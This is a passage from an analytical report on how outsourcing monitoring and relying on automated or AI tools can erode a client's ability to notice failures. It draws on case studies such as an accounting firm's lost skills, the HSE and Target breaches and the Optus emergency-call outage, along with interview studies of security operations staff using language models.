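The time FAMSyst saved made the unit more productive, so the managers saw no need to enforce training, and the accountants' attention fell further. Neither the managers nor the accountants noticed the loss of skill, because the work didn't require the skill while the program was running. Carol, the head of the unit, knew the subject well and was surprised by how little her staff knew. When she asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report.

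Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that the help function could have kept the accountants attentive, but that it mostly reassured them that an explanation was there if they wanted one. A client may feel similarly reassured by a contractual right to inspect its provider's logs, even if nobody ever looks at them.

The diagram fits the story well but has had little testing. The researchers chose it while analysing the interviews, then showed it to other accountants, who found it understandable and relevant. That makes it plausible but doesn't show what caused what. The step from lower attention to lost skill is the least certain. An accountant who carefully read every FAMSyst report might still have lost the ability to produce one unaided, because checking a calculation takes less knowledge than doing it. If Bainbridge was right that this kind of knowledge develops only through use, reminding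 the accountants to pay attention would have helped less than having them do a few clients' assets by hand each year.

The case also doesn't show that AccComp was wrong to install the program. The accountants became less attentive, much as the client in the earlier worked example cut its effort, which was a sensible response to a good monitor. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues don't put a figure on either the labour saved over seven years or the cost of relearning, so the firm may well have saved more than it lost.

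### Learning the work again

The accountants could still open old client records in an offline version of FAMSyst. They extracted spreadsheets from it and tried to reverse-engineer its method, which helped them solve some of the simpler cases. They also studied the program's manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law.

AccComp organised workshops around example cases and sent its accountants on Chamber of Commerce courses, and this time attendance was compulsory. It also had the accountants write their own manuals. Team leaders were no longer supposed to answer every question, so that knowledge would spread through the team. The firm later tried again to automate some of the repetitive work, but still expected staff to keep up their knowledge.

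The accountants regained their skills slowly. They were still struggling in November 2016 and were clearly improving by mid-2017. The earlier estimate that regular practice restores an eroded skill in weeks or months looks optimistic for work this intricate, much of which is done only at certain times of year.

AccComp could also still read its old records, buy expertise from the supplier, and draw on employees who understood tax law. A client that leaves its security provider on bad terms could lose the tools, the records and the experts at once.

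### How much had anyone lost?

The study is based on 25 interviews with 16 people between 2016 and 2020. Thirteen worked at AccComp, two at FAMSyst's supplier and one at the national association of accounting firms. The researchers went to AccComp to study how automation affected accountants' work and professional identity, and came across the loss of skill by chance. They therefore didn't choose the firm because of this problem, although they might not have written the paper if they hadn't found it.

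Only four of the employees had experienced the loss themselves, and they described it from memory. Nobody had tested their skills before FAMSyst was introduced or when it was withdrawn. The errors in the balance sheets are firmer evidence, because they show that the unit as a whole no longer knew everything the job required.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use "skill erosion" both for skills that people lose and for skills they are kept from developing. Sue had joined around 2001 and already had extensive experience with fixed assets, so she had skills to lose. Amy had joined around the time FAMSyst was introduced, and Mary's five years of service in 2016 suggest that she joined about three years later. Both could handle ordinary depreciation, but the software had always dealt with the harder cases for them, so their skill in those cases was largely undeveloped. John, the team leader, knew the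 work well when he arrived in about 2008, and he also said that skills had eroded. The evidence that experts lost skills therefore comes mainly from two people, Sue and John.

### A company that had just bought the systems

A client can also take over a system it has never understood. Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company, bought a set of computer systems about two months before attackers broke into them. In October 2025 the Federal Court of Australia ordered the company to pay A$5.8 million in penalties and criticised its "overreliance" on third parties.

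The attack affected at least 127 computers, and the company's outside provider monitored three of them. A client that knew this would have given little weight to any assurance from the provider that the attack was under control. The firewall, which controls traffic in and out of the network, kept its logs for only one hour. If an intruder had copied files at three in the morning, the firewall's record of it would have been gone before the day staff arrived. The NCSC advises keeping important logs for at least six months.

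Australian Clinical Labs probably never understood the systems it had bought, since two months is too short for a company to forget how its systems work. The case is a warning about buying systems and relying on others to understand them, but it isn't evidence that outsourcing erodes understanding over time. The company and the regulator agreed the facts before the hearing, so the court didn't hear competing accounts of how much the company knew or whether a larger in-house team would have done better.

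### Warnings that reached the client

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) runs the country's public health service. In May 2021 criminals disabled much of its computer network with ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. The HSE commissioned the consultancy PwC to investigate.

PwC found that the HSE's own antivirus software had raised alerts a week before the ransomware attack. On 7 May it detected Cobalt Strike, a tool that ransomware groups often use, on six servers, according to IT World Canada's *How falling for a phishing email led to a crippling ransomware attack*. Nobody at the HSE dealt with the alerts properly. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) records that staff at Beaumont Hospital spotted malicious activity on 12 May and told the HSE. The HSE identified the antivirus alerts only after its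 outside security provider pointed them out on 12 and 13 May. It had a specialist incident-response service on retainer but didn't call it in. The attackers set off the ransomware on 14 May.

The HSE therefore learned of the intrusion from its provider and a hospital, and learned how serious it was from the ransomware attack. The outside monitor was more alert than the HSE, and the problem was how the HSE handled the warning. The Irish Times' *Timeline to a cyberattack* reports PwC's view that the HSE had "insufficient cybersecurity expertise" to understand what it was seeing. Cohen and Levinthal's theory would predict this, since a warning is of little use to people who know too little to judge how serious it is.

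The same article reports that the Department of Health responded well to a similar warning of suspicious activity from its own security provider. The department contacted Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre and blocked the ransomware on most of its systems. Both organisations had an outside provider that raised the alarm before the ransomware ran, so having one can't explain why the outcomes differed so much. But this is only one comparison, and the department may have had a simpler network or a clearer warning.

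PwC's other findings suggest that the HSE had too little monitoring of any kind. The first computer the attackers infected hadn't had its antivirus definitions updated for over a year, according to The Stack, and more than 30,000 machines ran a version of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. PwC thought that modern monitoring would almost certainly have detected the attackers' methods. A manager could reasonably conclude that the HSE should have bought more outside help and hired people who could act on it.

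The American retailer Target also failed to act on a warning, although it had far better equipment. It began installing a $1.6 million detection tool from the security company FireEye six months before criminals stole its customers' card details in late 2013. Specialists in Bangalore monitored Target's computers around the clock and were to report anything suspicious to its security operations centre in Minneapolis.

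The tool raised alerts on 30 November, and again on 2 December when the intruders installed another version of their software. The Bangalore team documented the intrusion and warned Minneapolis but got no response, according to Dice's *Target Bosses Ignored IT Alert of Impending Breach* (2014). The people Bloomberg interviewed for the original story agreed that the tool had worked, but none could explain why nobody in Minneapolis responded. Target began investigating only in mid-December, after the US Department of Justice told it about the theft. Its investigators then found the alerts in the company's own logs. Schneier writes in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* that the alerts came before the intruders began sending the card data out of the network. The thieves took the financial and personal details of as many as 110 million customers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's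 *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014).

Target's case is only marginally about outsourcing, because the specialists in Bangalore seem to have been its own staff. The company bought the monitoring tool from outside but apparently split the monitoring between two of its own offices. The case does show that monitoring staff in a distant office can do their job and still fail to get a response. The Senate report adds little independent evidence on this point because it drew on information others had already published, as IBTimes UK's *US Senate report* notes.

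### An outage that callers noticed first

The Australian telephone company Optus had outsourced far more. In January 2018 Nokia (2018) announced a five-year agreement to manage Optus's network. Optus expected to make about 170 roles redundant, not all of them technical, and moved some technical roles to Nokia, according to ChannelNews' *Optus tightens its belt, axes 240 jobs after Nokia deal*. Nokia still ran network operations for Optus in September 2025, largely from Chennai in India.

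Shortly after midnight on 18 September, engineers preparing for a firewall upgrade at Optus locked a gateway that carried phone calls. They should have redirected its traffic first, but didn't. Ordinary calls were soon rerouted, but many calls to 000, Australia's emergency number, were not. Over almost 14 hours, people tried to reach the emergency services from 605 phone numbers, and those using 455 of them failed. The independent review that Optus's board commissioned from Kerry Schott linked two deaths to the outage. The government had earlier counted three.

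There were several chances to notice. The trade newsletter CommsDay examined the review in detail, in articles that TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, has republished.

| Time on 18 September | Signal | Who received it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes after the work began | Network alert | Nokia | Assumed that the planned work had caused it |
| About half an hour later | Second alert | Optus | Opened an incident and asked Nokia whether the upgrade was the cause; nobody investigated |
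| After the change | Rising rate of failed calls | Engineers checking the work | Didn't notice |
| 10:13 am to 2:11 pm | Five customers reported that they couldn't reach 000 | Optus's call centre | Followed a script and didn't pass the reports on |
| 1:31 pm | Notice from the ambulance service in South Australia | Optus | Tested emergency calls and declared a major incident at 1:51 pm |

Optus took more than 13 hours to learn that emergency calls were failing and another 49 minutes to tell Nokia to unlock the gateway. It gave that instruction at 2:20 pm, and emergency calls worked again within minutes.

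Nokia was both carrying out the work and judging whether an alert meant the work had gone wrong, an arrangement Schneier on Security warned against in 2002. But Optus had its own alert, and its engineers only asked Nokia about it. Each company could assume the other was dealing with the matter. Double moral hazard would be expected to cause trouble in that situation, though nobody has shown that either company was deliberately saving effort.

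The monitoring was also badly suited to the failure. Optus tracked emergency calls only as a national total. If it normally carried 500 an hour, the outage, which stopped just over 30 an hour, would have cut that total by 6 or 7%. Staff could have mistaken that for a quiet morning, even though three in four of the affected calls were failing. Telstra, a rival that runs the emergency call service, also noticed nothing unusual. It told a parliamentary inquiry that the 66 extra calls that reached other networks were too few to stand out over 14 hours, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. More skilled staff looking at the same totals would not have helped much.

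Optus was also slow to find out what its monitors had shown. Its chief executive, Stephen Rue, at first said that no alarms had indicated that emergency calls were failing, as iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage* reported. Schott later established that alerts had reached both companies within the first hour. Optus also underestimated the harm. On the afternoon of the outage, it told the federal communications department that up to ten calls might have been affected, according to DITRDCSA's *Opening Statement*.

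Both companies contributed to the mistake behind the outage. Optus had completed six upgrades of this type without locking a gateway. This time an Optus engineer chose to isolate the equipment as a precaution, but the instructions sent to Nokia didn't clearly say that the traffic had to be redirected. Nokia's staff then chose an outdated procedure from 2022 that left out the redirection, and three Nokia reviewers approved it. Cymek and Manzey's experiment on successive checkers suggests one reason three reviewers may catch few more errors than one reviewer would, but nobody has established why these three missed the omission.

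ChannelNews' *Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage* reported that Optus had "lost effective control" of its network operations after sending critical work offshore. CommsDay's much fuller account has no finding in those words. It describes criticism of how Optus managed the 2018 outsourcing contract, and a suggestion that low morale in the offshore team may have discouraged staff from challenging errors. It also reports that Optus's internal auditors had already identified many of the problems but lacked the standing to get them fixed, so in that respect Optus understood its weaknesses but did too little about them.

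In May 2025, four months before the outage, Optus's board decided to bring the work back in-house by May 2027. Rue has since sped this up, according to iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia*. The board's decision suggests that it already had doubts about the arrangement, but it isn't evidence that Optus's engineers had become less capable since 2018, and nobody measured their abilities before or after.

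Some of the review's judgements are also open to question. Schott attributed the mistakes to a lack of care and a failure to follow procedure. *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on Surfing Complexity, a blog by a writer on software failures, objects that the engineers followed the procedure they were given, but that it was wrong. It also criticises Schott for listing what people failed to notice without asking why it was hard to notice at the time. A court may examine some of this, because the Australian communications regulator, ACMA (2026), began proceedings against Optus in July 2026, alleging that it had breached two legal duties on 1,005 occasions.

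### Sorting the cases

The direct test proposed earlier included a follow-up in which staff are told that a failure exists, to see whether they can then find it. In most of these cases an outsider told the client that there was a failure, so what happened next gives a rough idea of what the client lacked.

| Client | What happened once someone pointed out the failure | Likeliest condition |
|---|---|---|
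| AccComp | Accountants couldn't correct the figures without consultants | Skill erosion in some staff and unformed skill in others, following complacency |
| Australian Clinical Labs | Firewall logs more than an hour old no longer existed | Understanding never formed, and no access to data |
| Irish health service | Staff still didn't treat the alerts as an emergency | Unformed skill |
| Target | Investigators found the alerts in the company's own logs | Possibly complacency |
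| Optus | Staff confirmed the fault and ordered the remedy within an hour | Complacency, with monitoring too coarse to show the fault |

The classification of Optus is fairly secure for the alerts, because both companies received one and neither investigated it. But the test was easy, because the engineers knew that someone had locked a gateway the night before. Erosion of the engineers' skill could also have contributed to the faulty instructions, but there is no record of their earlier skill to show whether it did.

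The Target case is harder to classify. The success of the company's investigators shows that it had the data, but those investigators may have been more expert than the staff who received the warning, and they knew what they were looking for. The security team in Minneapolis might have been overloaded or might not have trusted the new tool, and neither would be complacency.

The main uncertainty about the HSE is whether its staff once had more expertise. Nothing in the accounts of PwC's report suggests that they did, and the outdated equipment seems to be a sign of long neglect. If the HSE had a larger security team before it hired its provider, the case would look more like a loss of in-house expertise.

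The four conditions also don't quite cover the Australian Clinical Labs case. The firewall deleted the records almost as soon as it made them, so no change to the contract with the provider could have recovered them.

AccComp is the only case with evidence that experienced people lost a skill after years of delegating it, and its software did accounting rather than monitoring. In the other cases, clients ignored warnings, couldn't interpret them or had never understood their own systems. These weaknesses are serious for anyone who relies on an outside monitor, but a client could have had all of them before outsourcing anything.

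### The failures that lead to inquiries

Official inquiries examine failures and leave out the attacks that providers stopped, so they can't show how often outsourced monitoring fails or whether in-house monitoring fails less often.

Inquiries into failures can't show whether outsourcing monitoring changes the risk of missing an attack unless the reader also knows how many companies of each kind had no failure. Suppose 800 companies outsource their monitoring, 200 keep it in-house, and 2% of each group miss a serious attack in a given year. If every failure led to an inquiry, outsourcing would feature in 16 of the 20 inquiries, even though it made no difference to the risk. If outsourcing halved the risk, it would still feature in eight of 12.

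In-house teams also fail, as when an amiodarone alert stopped working at a Boston hospital that maintained its own software. At Ireland's Department of Health, the provider raised the alarm and the response was successful, but this is on record only because the same attackers succeeded at the HSE.

Investigators also see alerts differently from the people who received them. If planned maintenance sets off 500 alerts a year and only one points to a real fault, an engineer who dismisses them all is right 499 times, but the inquiry examines the one mistake. Schott called it "astounding" that staff could overlook alerts because of ongoing work. It would be less surprising if nearly all such alerts were harmless, but the published accounts of the review don't include the proportion that were. A provider's records would be a better guide, because a researcher could check every warning it sent,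 including false alarms, and count how many the client acted on.

The people who commission an inquiry can also affect what it covers. The HSE and Optus each paid for the investigation into their own failure. AAP's *Mistakes, gaps during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* reported that, after Schott's review, Optus's chairman said the board was taking action against individuals, including financial penalties. A board may find it easier to accept that individuals were careless than that it had outsourced too much, although Schott also criticised the company's governance.

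The selection of cases could also make outsourcing look safer than it is. Each of these failures eventually became obvious because criminals locked the files, callers couldn't get through or the authorities got in touch. An intruder who quietly copies a client's designs for years may cause none of these events. If the provider misses the intruder and the client can no longer detect one itself, there will be no inquiry, and the client will go on believing that its monitoring works.

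## What surveys, interviews and firm statistics show

Firm statistics and interviews, unlike official inquiries, can include clients for whom outsourcing went well. But the statistics mostly measure output and cost, and interviews depend on what people know about their own abilities.

### Productivity and the provider's knowledge

*Information Technology Outsourcing, Knowledge Transfer, and Firm Productivity* (Chang and Gurbaxani, 2012) provides the main statistical evidence that clients benefit from a provider's knowledge. It examines whether firms that outsourced IT became more productive than they would have been otherwise. A simple comparison with other firms can't answer this, because firms choose whether to outsource and the two groups may have differed from the start.

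Propensity-score matching, one of Chang and Gurbaxani's methods, estimates each firm's probability of outsourcing from its characteristics and then compares firms with similar probabilities. Suppose two manufacturers each had a 60% chance of outsourcing, based on their efficiency and debts, but only one did. The later difference in their productivity is a fairer estimate of the effect of outsourcing than the difference between all outsourcing firms and all others. But matching accounts only for characteristics in the data. If the one that outsourced also had a better head of IT, researchers would mistake that person's contribution for an effect of outsourcing. Chang and Gurbaxani therefore also used switching regression, which models the decision to outsource together with the productivity that would follow from each choice.

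Researchers found that outsourcing raised productivity at the firms that chose it, partly because of the providers' knowledge of IT. The size of the gain depended on how heavily the firm used IT. Firms most inclined to outsource gained the most, so a firm with good reasons to keep the work in-house shouldn't expect the same benefit.

The productivity figures can't show whether the client's own staff learned anything, despite the word "transfer" in the paper's title. A client can benefit from a provider's knowledge without acquiring any of it. If a provider sets up a company's servers well, output may rise whether or not anyone at the company could have done the same.

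Han, Kauffman and Nault (2012), in *Returns to Information Technology Outsourcing*, also found that IT outsourcing had a positive effect on output, using data on 60 US industries from 1998 to 2006. Industries that invested heavily in their own IT got higher returns from outsourcing. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that a firm needs knowledge of its own to use knowledge from outside. But industries that use a lot of IT may simply have more work worth outsourcing.

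Productivity is also a poor guide to whether a client notices failures, because savings arrive every year and serious failures are rare. Suppose outsourcing saves a firm 1% of its annual output but doubles the yearly chance of a serious missed failure from 1% to 2%. If such a failure costs 20% of a year's output, the expected loss rises by 0.2% of annual output. A researcher would record an average gain of 0.8%, even though the chance of a serious missed failure had doubled. A theft that nobody discovers might never appear in the accounts.

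Other research on IT outsourcing has a similar gap. Between 1992 and 2010, researchers published at least 164 empirical articles on the subject, containing 741 findings about how one variable related to another. This work includes the client's capabilities among the factors that help explain whether outsourcing succeeds, which is a separate question from how outsourcing affects those capabilities. *The impact of outsourcing information technology services on business operations* (Mtsweni, Mokwena and Moeti, 2021) lists outcomes from earlier research that include cost, service quality, responsiveness and user satisfaction, but not the ability to notice a failure. It lists loss of knowledge separately, as a common risk.

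### The view from one client's IT department

Mtsweni and colleagues interviewed ten members of the IT department at a South African electricity generating company that had outsourced IT services. Most said they had lost control of the IT environment, responses had become slower, and in-house staff no longer had the skills for first-line support, the initial help a user gets with a problem. One said that if the company could no longer pay its provider and had to take the work back, "there's very few people who'll say they are ready."

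This testimony is useful because it comes from a client's own staff, but it is less clear that they could no longer judge their provider. The paper's abstract states that IT departments "are not in a position to evaluate" the service because they have lost control and capability, but it presents this as background, not as a result. The interviews suggest that staff could judge some of the service quite well. They noticed delays, and one manager pointed out that she missed her own targets whenever the provider missed its targets. A fault that the provider has overlooked is much harder for staff to notice than a slow repair, and the interviewees weren't asked to find one.

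The provider lacked knowledge too. One manager had expected it to learn how the business worked, but it offered a standard service instead. Each side may then have only part of the knowledge needed to spot a failure. The provider might see that a billing server is running normally, while someone in-house knows that the month's bills should have gone out on Tuesday. If the two don't talk, neither notices that billing has stopped.

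Ten people at one company can't show how common any of this is, and nobody measured their skills before or after outsourcing. They also had a motive to blame the provider, since users judged the IT department by the provider's work. Outsourcing wasn't the only change that limited what they could do. The manager who missed her targets said her unit couldn't do things locally because the company had centralised its IT.

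### What a client takes with it when it leaves

In managed security, most of the interview evidence comes from providers. *Passing the Buck* (2015), a conference paper from the same project as Reyes Zúñiga's thesis, concluded that outsourcing the management of security incidents is viable for many organisations, but that changing providers frequently is a challenge. The first conclusion is weak evidence about clients, because no clients took part and providers are unlikely to say that their own service is not viable. Their accounts of what happens when a client leaves are more informative, because here the providers are describing their own practice.

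One provider told Reyes Zúñiga that it has a strict policy against passing on its rule sets, so it wipes security equipment before handing it to a new provider. Those rules can contain much of what a provider has learned about a client's network, such as an exception for the nightly backups or a special check on an old server that nobody can update. A client that has paid for five years of adjustments may therefore have to start again. The same provider does carry out a full transition for services such as running a firewall, and trains the people who will take over. Another provider warned that an outgoing firm has little incentive to help because it is losing the contract.

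Some providers do teach their clients. The provider that wipes its equipment also said that it educates less experienced clients, helps them set up their own SOC or incident response team, and offers consultants to work alongside them. It said it does this so that these clients can receive its services more efficiently. This could make a client better at acting on warnings but no better at detecting attacks alone. The independent expert in the thesis said that a company that outsources something it does badly often doesn't learn what it should be doing.

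Clients that already know a good deal seem best placed to benefit. According to one provider, organisations with security controls, trained staff and some idea of the threats they face get more from the service. Another said that decision-makers often don't know which threats they face or what information they need. Clients in that position can't easily tell whether a report has left out something important. They may not know who is doing the monitoring either, because providers resell one another's services.

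### The fear of missed attacks

Thurner and colleagues asked 25 security operations center (SOC) staff what happens when language models take over part of their work. Fifteen worked for in-house SOCs and ten for managed ones. They included seven analysts, nine engineers, three red-team specialists and six managers or security chiefs. In interviews that averaged 79 minutes, participants proposed uses for the models, rated how useful and feasible each would be, drew an ideal workflow, and then had to argue against their own design. They also rated five known risks, including made-up information and over-reliance.

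Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. A model that sorts alerts can filter out a real attack before anyone sees it. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," where "ghosts" meant false alarms.

Most of the participants therefore wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This would help only if people still checked carefully. Suppose a SOC gets 10,000 alerts a month, ten of them real attacks. With a strict setting, the model passes on 200 alerts, including eight of the attacks. If analysts miss 5% of the attacks they are shown, they catch 7.6 on average. With a cautious setting, the model passes on 2,000 alerts, including all ten attacks. If the extra work makes analysts miss 30% of the attacks, they catch seven on average, slightly fewer than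 with the strict setting.

The participants said people stop checking for several reasons, including time pressure, exhaustion, growing familiarity with the tool and how persuasively models explain wrong answers. They also thought that analysts feel less accountable when they share a decision with an AI. Some said that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, which is hard to reconcile with another common view in the interviews, that the models help junior staff most.

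### What SOC staff said about skills

For each claim, Thurner and colleagues recorded whether the participant had experienced the thing described or only expected it. The analyst's remark about reading conventional maps was a prediction. The manager's description of staff skipping reviews "again and again" was also a prediction, so it is weaker evidence of complacency than it first appears. A few participants admitted from their own experience that they don't always verify a model's output. No participant is reported as saying that they or a colleague had already lost a skill.

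Several participants described tools that remove a chance to learn. One security chief's SIEM writes its own search queries, which the chief found extremely helpful "because I don't need any technical knowledge". At another company, junior analysts can consult a searchable knowledge base instead of asking their senior colleagues, who then have time for other work. Naur would have seen a drawback in this, because he thought newcomers come to understand a system by working closely with people who already understand it.

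The same tools can also make a system easier to understand. One red-team specialist could not follow a log from an unfamiliar wireless controller. He gave a model the log and the device's documentation, and it helped him a lot. Without the model, he might have given up. It is unknown whether he could read the next log unaided.

Records of what analysts ask a model could help answer that kind of question. Thurner and colleagues cite a study by Singh and colleagues of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one security provider made over ten months. In 31% of the queries, the analyst wanted to understand a command. A researcher could check how often the same analyst asked about the same command. An analyst who asks every month is using the model as a substitute for knowing what the command does. One who asks only once has probably learned it, although some analysts might stop asking because they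 no longer look at commands at all.

The interviews have other limits. All the participants already had experience with language models, most were in Western Europe, and the researchers recruited many of them through their own contacts. Thurner and colleagues acknowledge that some may have exaggerated how carefully they check model output. Participants' practice also differed from their recommendations in at least one respect. Almost all agreed that hosting models on an organisation's own premises would prevent data leaks, yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud models at work.

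The study also wasn't designed to compare in-house and managed SOCs. Its ten participants from managed SOCs worked for the providers, so the study, like Reyes Zúñiga's thesis, lacks clients' accounts of what they can still do themselves.

### An AI assistant at work in a university

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of what analysts did with an AI assistant as well as what they said about it. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a large university's security operations center (SOC) for about 14 months. They did the SOC's ordinary work and built an assistant that investigates an alert, gathers evidence from other systems and drafts a report. The assistant ran on the SOC's own hardware and could read data but not change anything. An analyst still had to decide what the alert meant and file the final report.

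Other experienced analysts could use the assistant during the last four months. The researchers examined all 108 tickets, or alert records, for which these analysts used the assistant between 29 April and 31 July 2026. Six analysts took part, but three handled 100 of the tickets.

| Part of the assistant's draft | Tickets in which the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| Text, in whole or in part | 98 of 108 (91%) |
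| Recommended action | 74 of 108 (69%) |
| Verdict on the alert | 72 of 108 (67%) |

The analysts thus relied on the assistant's investigation more than on its judgement. Most disagreements arose because the assistant was too cautious. It called 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from the same rule, which detects a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Such connections might look suspicious on a company's network, but the analysts knew that students at the university often set them up. None of the systems the assistant could search contained this information.

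In seven other cases, the assistant called an alert malicious and the analyst called it benign. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear error by the assistant and the other six matters of judgement. In that one, a computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their own internet address. Some malware uses such sites, so the alert included a link to an example of that malware as background. The assistant mistook the example for malware found on the computer and reported an infection. The analyst rejected this, which shows that at least one person was still reading the evidence critically.

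By contrast, the published counts imply that analysts agreed with the assistant on all 38 alerts it called harmless. Any attack the assistant mistook for a harmless alert would be in this group. The verdicts may all have been right, since most alerts are harmless, or the analysts may have checked them less carefully. Even if the assistant were wrong about 2% of the alerts it called harmless, a sample of 38 would have a 46% chance of containing no errors (0.98³⁸ ≈ 0.46). Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, and Banstola and colleagues caution that the analysts can't serve as independent judges of accuracy because they had already seen the assistant's reasoning.

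The analysts were initially reluctant to use the assistant because it reported other security tools' findings as text, and they couldn't tell whether the model had made them up. One analyst insisted on repeating the searches by hand. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each result. The analysts had used the assistant on three tickets in the four weeks before the change, and they used it on 105 in the nine weeks after. They kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of those 105 tickets.

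A screenshot lets an analyst confirm a result without repeating the search, but it can't show whether the assistant searched for the right thing. In the mistaken malware case, the assistant looked up the example in a well-known malware database. A screenshot of that page would have been genuine but unrelated to the computer in question. Screenshots also can't reveal a search that the assistant should have made but didn't.

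The final reports could also make a later reader too confident. In 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the assistant's statement that it was uncertain. The analyst may have had a good reason, as with the students' connections, but a manager who reads only the closed ticket won't see that statement or know why the analyst deleted it.

Only analysts whom the managers considered experienced could use the assistant, because they were less likely to overlook its errors. All of them had worked in the SOC for at least six months. Most analysts there are students who stay for one or two years, so the SOC depends on a steady supply of people who have learned to investigate alerts unaided. If new recruits used the assistant from their first day, almost everyone who had learned without it could be gone in as little as two years. The trial was too short to show what would happen then, and nobody tested the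 analysts' unaided skill.

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the tool's heaviest users spent 30% to 50% less time on each ticket. That figure depends partly on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes by hand. The researchers had also built the tool themselves and tested it in the SOC where they worked, so they could help colleagues adapt it. A client that buys a finished product may find it harder to adapt to its own network, and its staff may see less of how the tool produces its results.

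### Forecasts of lost skills

The research and advisory company Gartner has predicted that 75% of security operations center (SOC) teams will lose foundational skills by 2030. People sometimes cite forecasts like this as survey results, but the percentage is a prediction and doesn't measure skills that teams have already lost.

It would also be hard to check in 2030 without a record of what teams can do now. Suppose a test in 2030 finds that three-quarters of SOC teams can't investigate an intrusion without AI. If half of all teams already couldn't in 2026, and none of those has learned since, only a quarter of all teams lost the ability in between. All the failing teams might need training, but only that quarter would be evidence of skill erosion since 2026.

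### Why people may not know what they have lost

SOC staff who are surveyed about whether relying on a provider or an AI has weakened their skills may not notice a loss, because people tend to judge their skill by how well their work is going, and with a good monitor it goes well. At the accounting firm, neither the managers nor the accountants noticed the loss until the firm withdrew its software. In the circuit-board experiment, people who worked with the robot rated their effort as high but missed more defects.

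Errors also run the other way, since someone who still has a skill may worry about having lost it. Let p be the share of people who have really lost a skill, s the share of those people who realise it, and f the share of everyone else who wrongly believe that they have lost it. The share who report a loss is then

p·s + (1 − p)·f.

Suppose a quarter of those who have lost a skill realise it (s = 0.25), and a fifth of those who have not lost one think they have (f = 0.20).

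| True share who have lost the skill | Share who report a loss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 40% | 22% |
| 80% | 24% |

The survey result hardly changes even when the true share of people who have lost the skill changes greatly. With 400 respondents the margin of error is about four percentage points, so a single survey could barely distinguish a profession in which nobody had lost the skill from one in which most people had. The numbers are hypothetical, but the problem arises whenever s and f are close. A larger sample would make the survey more precise, but s and f would still be unknown.

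Self-reports are more useful for some of the four conditions than for others. People usually know whether they can open a log, so their answers are good evidence of lost access. They can also remember skipping a check, although they may not want to admit it. Skill erosion is harder to recognise in oneself, particularly after years without trying the task. An unformed skill may be the hardest to recognise, because a recruit who has always worked with a monitor has no earlier performance for comparison.

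The electricity company's staff could at least compare their present work with their earlier work. But when they said the department had lost its support skills, they may partly have meant that support was no longer their job. It would have been more useful to ask when each of them last fixed a user's problem without the provider. People might misremember the date, but they wouldn't need the lost skill to answer. If most said four years ago, a researcher would have good reason to test their skills, however they rated themselves.

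## Which measures keep a client able to notice failures

A client has to give its staff practice, test them and keep the data they would need to notice failures. Asking staff whether they still feel capable won't protect the client, because people may not know which skills they have lost.

| Measure | Conditions it mainly addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Regular unaided work | Skill erosion, unformed skill | Slower or worse results while people work alone |
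| Exercises with the monitor switched off | Unformed skill, lost access | Several days of staff time for each exercise |
| Planted test failures | Complacency | Planning, and the risk of confusion with real incidents |
| Independent checks of a random sample | Complacency | Steady use of skilled staff, with little chance of catching rare failures |
| Client-held logs | Lost access | Storage and privacy obligations |
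| Rotation of staff through monitoring | Unformed skill | Training time and disruption to other work |

### Working without the monitor

In regular unaided work, staff do the monitoring themselves part of the time. On Monday mornings, for example, a client's analysts might investigate every alert without seeing the provider's verdicts.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested a brief return to manual work in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). Participants in a flight simulation noticed few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then did the automated task by hand for ten minutes, and they noticed significantly more failures after the automation took over again. Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a skill, so the result suggests that manual work can reduce complacency, at least for a while.

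In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. If the same holds in security, an analyst's ability to read a log may outlast the ability to notice that a log feed has stopped, so practice should concentrate on noticing such failures.

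The colonoscopy studies are less encouraging. The Polish doctors worked without AI in nearly half of their winter procedures, so if the AI caused the fall in their detection rate, that much unaided practice didn't prevent it. The Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, but their unaided detection held steady or improved.

Feedback may matter as much as the amount of practice. A doctor who misses a polyp while working alone usually never finds out. In security, the client can leave the monitor running, so the network stays protected, but hide its results from the analyst until he or she has reached a decision. The analyst then sees the results and learns what he or she missed.

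Practice also has to be compulsory. The accounting firm's staff ignored optional courses, and Shen and Tamkin found that many programmers used AI even when the experiment's rules forbade it.

An exercise with the monitor switched off goes further, because the client has to manage without its provider. Staff find out which passwords they don't have, which logs they can't open and which tasks the provider did without being asked. The accounting firm went through this unprepared in 2015. A week's rehearsal on one customer's accounts might have revealed that nobody else was recording the depreciation differences.

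A client can also rehearse on recorded or staged data. For *Toss If Perishable* (2026), Hahn, Cherry and colleagues attacked a small network of 15 virtual machines and kept the records. They then gave students a ticket describing the suspected attack, a diagram of the network and a list of who had access to what. The students had to request any further data, and in the first scenario they also had to explain why they wanted it. The researchers had simplified the data so that students could read it without a particular security tool.

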